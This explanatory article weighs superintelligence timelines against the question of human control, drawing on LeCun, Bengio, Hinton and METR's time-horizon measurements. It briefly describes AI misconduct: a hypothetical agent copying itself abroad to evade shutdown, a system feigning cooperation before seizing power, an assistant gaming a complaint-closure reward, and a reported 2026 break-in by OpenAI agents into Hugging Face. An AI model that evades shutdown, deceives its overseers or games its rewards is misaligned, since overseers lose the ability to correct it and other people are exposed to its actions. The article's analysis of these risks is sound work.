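# Whether superintelligent AI is decades away and whether humans could control it

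## What is in dispute, and who holds which view?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or planning a delivery route. Some companies, including Meta and Alibaba, now openly aim to build machines that would do nearly all such tasks better than any person, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Researchers disagree about how soon anyone could succeed and about whether people could still direct or stop such machines once they existed. The disagreement about control is more serious, because some who expect people to lose control also expect humanity not to survive it.

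### The terms

Most well-known AI products, including ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical system that learns skills from data. Its developers first train it to predict text, then to answer questions, reason and use tools. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. If a user asks why a program crashes, a chatbot replies with advice, while an agent may open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again until they pass. Worries about control are mostly about agents, because they act before anyone has read their output.

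Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. An example would be a single system that could take over a firm's accounts, contracts and engineering drawings and do them at least as well as the staff did. Definitions vary. Amadori and colleagues use the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform, which, read literally, includes manual work. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic in this dispute, dislikes the term. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, an interview, he objects that human intelligence is not general, because people are specialists and a thirty-dollar gadget beats them at chess. He says that people who talk about AGI really mean human-level AI. He prefers to call advanced machine intelligence "artificial super intelligence", because that label assumes nothing about the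 nature of human intelligence. He objects to the vocabulary more than the substance, since in the same interview he says he has no doubt that machines will at some point match humans in every domain.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. A system as far ahead of every biologist, lawyer and programmer as the best chess programs are ahead of grandmasters would qualify, but a chess program alone does not because it can only play chess. Some writers use a stricter definition; Fortune (2026), reporting from the World Economic Forum in Davos, defines it as AI smarter than all humans combined. Two people who give different dates for superintelligence may therefore not be predicting the same thing, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing the dates.

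People have control over an AI system if they can set its goals, see what it does, correct it and shut it down. Suppose a company lets an agent buy its supplies, and the agent starts ordering from a supplier the company has banned. A manager who can see the orders, halt the agent, change its instructions and start it again still has control, however annoying the episode. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The purchasing agent would be a case of it if it had copied itself to computers abroad and went on ordering after the company had switched off the original, with nobody able to reach the copies. (An agent that breaks out of its test environment, and that engineers then halt, falls somewhere in between. Much of the recent argument is about how much anyone may infer from such cases.)

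Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. If developers reward a customer-service assistant for every complaint it closes, and it learns to close complaints without solving them, the assistant is misaligned. The developers may still fully control it, since they can switch it off and retrain it. Alignment and control are therefore separate protections, and people can survive the failure of one if the other holds. Pessimists fear a system that is both misaligned and too capable for anyone to switch off.

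An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be one, and so would a world in which people lived on, perhaps comfortably, but could not change what the machines running the factories and armies did. Amadori and colleagues describe a range of ways theorists think this could happen. In some, a single system pretends to cooperate and then seizes power. In others, people hand over one function after another until they no longer have the means to make decisions.

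### Timing and control are separate questions

People on both sides confuse the question of when superintelligent AI will arrive with the question of whether people could control it. LeCun told journalists in Seoul in October 2026 that AI taking over the world was science fiction, because current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His argument covers only today's machines and leaves open what would happen with machines that were smart enough, which he agrees will come. The opposite mistake, which is just as common, is to treat rapid progress on tests of ability as evidence about whether people could control superintelligent AI, when by itself it is evidence only about when such AI might arrive.

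When superintelligence will arrive and whether humans could control it are separate questions, and the best evidence is that people who agree on one disagree on the other. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" and "extinction" camps both expect superintelligence soon and largely agree about the pace. The dominance camp expects whoever builds it first to control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else, while the extinction camp expects nobody to control it. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without upending civilisation. Combining the two questions gives four positions, but none of the three camps has an obvious place for someone who expects superintelligence late and still fears it, although that view is coherent.

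| | People can keep control | People probably lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Far (decades)** | Yann LeCun (AMI Labs) | Those who want preparation to start early, such as Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell in 2014 |
| **Near (about ten years or less)** | With effort: Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |

These placements hold up unevenly against what the people concerned have said.

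LeCun is firm on control but less firm on timing than his reputation suggests. In March 2025 he said there was "absolutely no way" of reaching human-level AI within two years, according to Windows Central's *Meta's Chief AI scientist says "AI is not replacing people"*. That forecast runs only to March 2027. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said machines that surpass humans across the board would arrive "maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine" (French Tech Journal, 2026). He was 65 at the time, so "decades" is a fair reading, though his wording was tentative. He was more certain that superintelligence would eventually arrive, telling another Indian audience that month that there was "no doubt" it would, but not through large language models (ThePrint, *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*).

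The physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors made the case for worrying early about a distant superintelligence in *The Independent* in May 2014, before the present AI boom. They argued that if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would land in a few decades, it would not be sensible to put off preparing until it landed. This argument does not depend on superintelligence being near. However, few prominent people now clearly hold this position, and we cannot tell from a 2014 article when its surviving authors now expect superintelligence.

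The heads of the large AI companies have been clear about timing. Altman said at the New Delhi summit that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Amodei wrote in an essay, quoted in Business Today's *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'*, that he suspected AI able to do most or all jobs would arrive in much less than five years. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving within the decade, though not with models built exactly like today's, Fortune reported. By May he thought it possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). One can therefore think, as LeCun does, that present designs fall short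 and still expect the missing pieces soon.

The "with effort" label for Altman's and Amodei's views on control is partly an inference. *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Altman paired his forecast with a call for a global body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Amodei has called for a slower race to build the most advanced AI systems, warning that people could otherwise lose control of them. Because both men propose such measures while continuing to build AI, they probably think control is achievable if companies and governments work at it, but neither statement is a promise that it will be achieved.

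Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would escape control and kill everyone, whoever built it. Their placement in the "near" row is less certain than their placement on control, because they consider the date much harder to predict than the outcome. They reject the idea that anyone could safely wait to find out.

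The two questions are distinct, but an answer to one can depend on an answer to the other. LeCun expects engineers to reach superintelligence slowly, starting with weak systems and building in obedience as they go. If large language models reached it first, and quickly, he would have to restate his reasons for confidence about control, because these would not be the kind of machines he had proposed or expected. A later date also helps the pessimists' cause in one way, by leaving more years for alignment research.

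### How three laureates came to differ

LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies all the systems in question. They had spent years reviving neural networks when most of the field had little interest in them. Journalists call them the "godfathers" of AI. In 2025 they were also among the winners of the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

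The views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun diverged soon after ChatGPT appeared. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and that month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun thought such fears absurd and said he had never believed that AI systems were intrinsically dangerous, according to Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru”*, a Romanian retelling of a *New York Times* interview. Their views have not moved closer since. In CBS News' *AI risks*, broadcast in September 2026, Hinton discussed the risks of AI that teaches itself to become smarter. A few days later Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, described LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

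In March 2025, when he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun made his most quoted remark on control: with future AI systems, including superintelligence, "we're going to be their boss". He was discussing jobs on stage with Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, at Nvidia's annual conference. Windows Central attributes to LeCun the line that AI was not replacing people but giving them power tools, while Entrepreneur's *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'* attributes it to Dally, with LeCun replying. LeCun said AI might replace people at some point, but he did not think people would accept that. He expected everyone to have a staff of superintelligent assistants, and said he liked working with people smarter than he was.

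In that setting, LeCun's remark is a prediction about who will give the orders at work, and it assumes the staff will accept them. Entrepreneur reports that he also addressed loss of control, saying he did not believe in a catastrophe in which a superintelligent machine wants to take over, because people would design such machines step by step to have no aim except the tasks people set. He returns to the comparison in LeCun and Manyika, where he likens a scientist's relationship with AI to a doctoral adviser's relationship with a student, except that the adviser wants the student to become autonomous eventually. His critics doubt that anyone knows how to build such a capable AI and reliably keep it from becoming autonomous.

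Bengio is one of them. At Davos in January 2026, he said that companies are making these systems more and more powerful without "the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake", in an interview that Sharma (2026) reported in *Davos 2026*. He thinks governments must plan for the possibility of human-level machines within the next decade. In 2023 he estimated that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away, a range that includes both "near" and "far" dates. He is more certain about the danger. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed treaties like those for nuclear weapons, in an interview carried by The Straits Times as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. He called the destruction of humanity one extreme among several outcomes, and said that a shutdown of the banking system would also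 be very serious. He sounded no calmer on 24 November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, where he worried that society is not ready for what is coming.

Both men have institutions that depend on their views. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his start-up, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion on the premise that the rest of the industry is starting from the wrong place, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy advanced AI and that won 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany in September 2026. The public record since 2023 shows that both men held their views before they received this funding, so their interests justify examining their arguments closely but not dismissing them.

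### Why the quarrel sharpened in 2026

In 2026 the pessimists, who for years had argued mainly from theory, could point to events. Bengio said in February, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and now had evidence behind them. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Employees of leading AI companies then resigned with public warnings, the heads of some of those companies began to call for a slower pace, and President Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes". Bengio saw the break-in as an example of the central threat, machines acting on their own. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" because the agents had done exactly what their operators asked, inside badly designed enclosures.

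## Can language models lead to superintelligence, or is another design needed?

LeCun accepts that machines will one day surpass people, but he doesn't expect those machines to be large language models. If he is right, the companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on language models are further from superintelligence than they tell their investors, and everyone else has more time to prepare. Some parts of his case have held up, but he has had to revise others.

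### What LeCun thinks is missing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible token a probability, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun argued that a system built this way, unlike people and many animals, does not understand the physical world, has no persistent memory, and can reason and plan only in a very primitive way. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he complained that soundbites had reduced his view to "dead end", when he had meant a dead end only for reaching human-level AI. He expects later systems to keep a language model for turning thoughts into words.

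One of LeCun's reasons is that a language model does the same amount of computation for each token, because it passes the text through a fixed number of layers. A model that must answer yes or no therefore does as much computation to decide whether seven is odd as to decide whether a bridge will stand. People take longer over the bridge question because they imagine loads, weather and ways the bridge might fail.

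Engineers have worked around this by having models write out their working before they answer. Each extra token brings another pass through the network, so a model can use more computation on a harder question. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. LeCun objects that most human thinking does not use words. Someone who imagines a water bottle turned on its side, for example, does not first describe it to themselves. But he told Digital Watch's audience that mathematics was "a special case, or perhaps coding", since people do work those out on paper.

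### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of text used to train a language model with the amount of visual data a child receives. In the 2024 interview he estimated that a large model is trained on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to finish. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in a little over 10^15 bytes. On these figures, the child has received more than fifty times as much data as the model.

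The result depends heavily on the figure of 20 megabytes a second. A blog post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, cites an estimate of about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes together, though this comes from an answer on a question-and-answer site and is not definitive. LeCun's later versions of the comparison use the lower rate. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on stage in Paris in July 2026 he put the text and the visual data at roughly 10^14 bytes each. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese report from December 2026, gives his figures as 20 trillion tokens of three bytes, or 60 terabytes of text, against nearly 100 terabytes of vision. These later figures reduce the child's lead from fiftyfold to a factor of two or less.

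Because the totals are so close, the argument has to rest on the kind of data. Fridman objected in 2024 that language is highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that language only approximates what people perceive and that most of what they know comes from dealing with the world directly. He acknowledged that philosophers and his own colleagues are split on this. Children born blind complicate the comparison because they miss the visual data and still learn that objects fall. LeCun could answer that touch has a similar bandwidth, a claim he made later in the same interview. Neither man has measured how much useful information text or vision contains, and until someone does, the byte count cannot show that text is too little.

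LeCun's better evidence is how quickly people learn. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), he said that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas developers with millions of hours of recorded driving still cannot train a car to drive itself by imitation alone. His point is that the teenager has also learned something from seventeen years of watching things move that the recordings have not supplied.

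### Do errors pile up?

LeCun also argues that long answers from a language model are bound to go wrong, because every new token carries some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. The software company Lokad writes this argument as a formula on its blog. If each step fails independently with probability e, an answer of n steps is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 steps is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 steps is right about 0.004% of the time.

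A system is more likely to complete a long task if it can find and repair its own mistakes. If it repairs 99% of them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from one in a hundred steps to one in ten thousand, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Steps in the answer | No errors caught | 90% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
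| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

The reliability of an answer still falls exponentially with its length, but each tenfold reduction in uncaught errors allows an answer ten times as long at the same reliability. The argument therefore shows how good error correction must be for work of a given length, but sets no fixed limit on what language models can do.

LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". It doesn't hold, which sometimes helps the model and sometimes hurts it. Most tokens in an answer are easy, and if a 1,000-token answer contains only ten real decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, the answer will be right about 90% of the time even without correction. But a model that has misread the question will probably misread it again when it checks its work, so it will miss the errors that follow from the misreading.

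The formula also assumes that a model can't recover from a wrong step. Reasoning models weaken this assumption more than the others, because they can try an approach, notice a contradiction and go back. How often they notice depends on the subject. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun points out that a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so developers can build a system that rates its own output. For most other questions, a person has to judge which answer is good. People can pay experts to do this for common questions, but there are endless uncommon ones, and a system that looked brilliant a minute earlier "suddenly looks totally stupid" when asked one.

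LeCun also argues that some reasoning models are not really language models. In the same conversation he describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, and he says these are "no longer pure LLMs". He told Digital Watch's audience that something will reach human level, and that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". This makes his thesis difficult to refute, because almost any success could be credited to some other kind of system if engineers had added search, memory or a checking program to the original network. The label matters less for timing than whether today's companies can reach human level by adding parts to what they already have, or must start again with a different kind of training. LeCun makes the stronger claim that they must start again.

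### The exception for mathematics and software

In 2024 LeCun said that language models "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan". By February 2026 he was calling them advanced retrieval systems "outside narrow domains", MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, and he mentioned that they win mathematical Olympiads. 박 reports that in Seoul that October, LeCun said current AI only replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

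That is a large exception. Olympiad problems are new to the contestants, who cannot look up the proofs. Software is also a wide field, since an agent that can write and run programs can do much of what people do with computers. The claim that systems built on language models cannot reason was too strong, and LeCun no longer makes it without the exception.

He can fairly answer that these two fields are unusual. A program either passes its tests or fails them. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have software called a proof assistant check every line, which catches errors far more reliably than a second reading by the same model. The proof assistant confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person must still judge whether that statement means what the author claims. A proof in ordinary prose needs a human referee. On this view, the exception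 fits the error calculation, which predicts that systems will do well over long chains of steps where something outside the model catches nearly every mistake, and worse elsewhere.

If so, much depends on how many other subjects offer such a check. Engineers can test many designs in simulation. Chemists can test a compound, though it takes days and costs money. Nobody can quickly test advice on how to run a ministry. This suggests that progress will be uneven, and faster in subjects where answers can be checked quickly and at little expense, but it gives no particular reason to expect progress to stop. It is also unclear how much of the skill a model gains from checkable problems carries over to the rest.

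LeCun has conceded least about the physical world. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said current systems "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". In Seoul, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. His usual examples are household robots and "Level 5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, within areas their operators have mapped, but LeCun says existing autonomous vehicles "cheat", according to Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. In the same talk, he said that current systems understand the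 world less well than a house cat.

Even if LeCun's cat comparison is true, a machine could be superintelligent without being able to clear a table, because the term covers only intellectual work. His argument needs the further premise that a system must grasp the physical world to excel at intellectual work. That premise is plausible for some of that work. He argued at Brown that an agent that cannot predict the results of its actions has a bad and possibly dangerous way of choosing them. But an agent working on software can often do without prediction, because it can make a change, see what happens and undo it. That method fails when a mistake is harmful or permanent, as in surgery or a chemical plant. So LeCun's argument is stronger for a system that must run factories, laboratories or robots by itself than for one that works through computers.

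### Predicting what matters

LeCun's alternative is a response to a failed attempt to learn from video. For about ten years, he and his colleagues at Meta trained networks to predict the next frames of a video, hoping that the networks would learn how the world works. The method works for text because a network can give a probability to each of a finite number of tokens, but no one knows how to do the same for every possible picture. If a camera pans across a room, a system might predict that a wall is coming but cannot predict the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. A network that has to predict every pixel uses its resources on such details and produces a blurry picture.

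The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, predicts a short description of the next scene instead of all its details. An encoder network turns each scene into such a description, in the form of a list of numbers. A predictor network takes the description of the present scene and a possible action, and predicts the description of the next scene. Training reduces the distance between that prediction and the encoder's description of the actual next scene. LeCun compares this with the gas law in physics, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the position of each molecule.

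The network can easily make perfect predictions without learning anything if the encoder gives every scene the same description. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA consists of preventing it. *LeWAM* (2026), for example, uses a method LeCun co-developed that pushes the descriptions towards a spread-out bell-curve distribution so that they cannot all be alike.

A trained predictor of this kind is a world model, which a machine can use to plan. The machine tries out sequences of actions inside the model, compares each predicted end state with the description of the goal, and carries out the sequence that comes closest. LeCun wants to build safety into this procedure by penalizing harmful outcomes.

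The best-known test came from Meta in June 2025. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video. The model then correctly identified the action in 77.3% of short clips on a standard test of motion understanding. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it controlled robot arms in places it had never encountered. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the arms could grasp and move objects without training on the particular task. The small amount of robot data needed supports LeCun's claim that watching video teaches something useful about acting. The same paper also describes connecting the video encoder to a large language model to answer questions about videos, so the two designs can work together.

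However, people gave the robot intermediate goals, and it worked out how to reach each one. LeCun illustrates the remaining problem with a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller must break the journey into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then break the first part into leaving the office and finding a taxi, and so on down to muscle movements. In 2024 he said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels. Language models can already write the upper levels of such a plan, which is one reason to suspect that a successful system will combine both approaches.

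Speed is a problem too. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), another survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action. That is much faster than the four minutes or so needed by a comparable method that generates pixels, but too slow for driving a car. Newer versions are much faster. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel, a JEPA system from 2026, plans six times as fast as V-JEPA 2. Success rates differ less. In the same table, V-JEPA 2 succeeds in 71.2% of planning tasks, LeWorldModel in 68.9% and the paper's own system in 75.8%. That system's developers made the comparison themselves, and even in their results it fails about one task in four.

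*Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) bears on LeCun's definition of a world model. It proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot by itself determine what a different action would have led to in the same unseen conditions, however much data it has. For example, if a boat misses a dock because of a current that nobody could see, the model cannot tell whether a different turn of the rudder would have worked in that current. The paper proposes a correction that starts with the actual outcome and adds the model's prediction for the other action minus its prediction for the action taken. On four simulators, this raised the share of variation in outcomes that the system could account for from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining. However, simulators are far simpler than a real harbour, and the paper identifies cases in which the method fails, such as when outcomes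 jump abruptly.

Even if language models need a world model, it does not have to be a JEPA. Other researchers who want world models reject LeCun's advice to stop reconstructing pictures. In November 2026 a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal description and then turns the prediction back into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that PAN 2's developers say this lets them compare predictions with what really happens. They also claim strong results on tests of physical consistency.

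LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is a bet that another design will be needed. Its stated aim is a system that understands physics, has persistent memory and plans complex actions, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026, when the company was less than three months old, investors valued it at $3.5 billion before their investment, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports. According to The Next Web, LeCun said in Paris in July that the near-term uses of world models are industrial, such as controlling factories and engines, and that this was part of why he left Meta, whose business is connecting people.

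In September 2026, AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said that the company was still doing research and had no products or timetable to announce, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. AMI had indicated in April that it expected to have nothing to sell for about five years, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch's median date for AMI's first public release is May 2028. In *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, the firm estimates a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028. These are one firm's forecasts, but AMI's own schedule also implies that a fair comparison of the two designs is some years away.

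### LeCun's changing dates

LeCun has been known for saying "decades" since at least April 2017, when he ran AI research at Facebook and told the *Wall Street Journal* that machines that match human intelligence were still decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

He sounded different in July 2025, when he told Digital Watch's audience that systems that match or surpass people in nearly all domains "may arrive fairly soon, possibly within the next decade". He added that five years was the shortest time he could imagine for even being on a good path, and that it would probably take more than ten. Digital Watch's summary of the session turned this into human-level AI within five to ten years, which leaves out most of his caution. At a World Economic Forum panel he predicted a new kind of AI architecture within three to five years, but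 that forecast does not cover when machines would match people.

Between 2017 and 2025, the predicted date moved only two years earlier, from 2037 to 2035. Most of the drop from two decades to one comes from the eight years between the estimates.

He has been more guarded again in 2026. In February he said that superintelligence might not come in his lifetime. In April, at Brown, he said that researchers might "at the very best" be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, and that AI had turned out harder than expected throughout its 70-year history. He had made almost the same forecast nine months earlier, so his earliest date had slipped by nine months.

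In Paris in September, LeCun said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge, but not in the next three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His forecast rules out superintelligence only until September 2029. Alliancy's reporter also noticed an awkward consequence of his position. If only a machine that surpasses people could pose the dangers Amodei describes, and language models cannot become one, then the systems to worry about are the world models LeCun intends to build.

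## What do measured trends say about when?

LeCun bases his dates on what he thinks present systems lack. Other forecasters measure how fast the systems are improving and work out when they would reach a given level if that rate continued. Most of them rely on time horizons estimated by the non-profit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

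### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of each task's successful times. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. If nobody finishes a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

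A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

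A model's 80% time horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model first scored 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a success curve with a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a twenty-hour one.

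A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's human testers came to each task without background knowledge, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do a job that takes such an experienced person five hours.

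### The series since GPT-4

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
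| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Measured March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | not reported in the press |

The first five rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. They are slightly too high for the strongest models because METR's calculation contained a penalty that made every fitted curve too shallow. When METR removed the penalty in March, recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, and its interval comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The interval for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which also reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR calls any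 measurement above 16 hours on this set unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR's researchers published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold each year. These figures are second-hand, and because the tasks have changed, the last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others.

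The doubling time also depends on the year in which the trend line starts. In METR's January analysis, it was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

### From a work week to a work year

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times 16 hours, or just under seven doublings. If Mythos Preview's time horizon really was 16 hours in March 2026, the date for a 2,000-hour task follows from the doubling time.

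| Starting point | Doubling time | A 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | 89 days | late 2027 |
| The same | 4 months | mid-2028 |
| The same | 196 days | end of 2029 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | 3.6 months | spring 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80% success, March 2026 | 4 months | early 2029 |

The four-hour figure for Mythos Preview at 80% success comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who disputes what such figures mean. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two doublings, which delays the date by less than a year at this pace.

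These dates are for a machine that can take on long software projects and get half of them right, not for superintelligence. A competent engineer can finish such a project, even if it takes a year. METR's scale can't measure abilities beyond those of the best people, because it rates tasks by how long people take to finish them. A machine that can do long software projects might speed up AI research, which is one reason forecasters care about the date, but the trend line doesn't include that effect.

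### A second yardstick

Epoch AI, a research institute, found a speed-up in AI progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no comparable speed-up on a test where models could not use outside tools, but it had too little early data to be sure. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

The institute also combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 note, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent pace.

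The agreement between the two measures suggests that METR's trend is not peculiar to its own tasks. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because both measures depend on questions with answers that someone can mark. The index also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a scale on which each point means the same amount of extra ability, as each degree means the same rise in temperature. So although the index rises by a steady 14 points a year, ability may not be growing steadily. METR's hours do mean something outside the test, but going from one hour to two may be much easier than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

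### How wrong could the horizons be?

In January, METR's set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that almost all the progress of 2025 took place between one and four hours, a range with just 14 tasks. A few lucky results can therefore greatly change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out tasks whose details were public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also found that if Opus 4.6 had made no mistakes on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen to nine hours, because better results on easy tasks would have made the fitted curve steeper. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has insisted that the estimate is very noisy.

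Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also argues that the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative. If he is right and skilled people need only a third of the time METR recorded, every horizon shrinks to a third, and at four months per doubling the dates come about six months later. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

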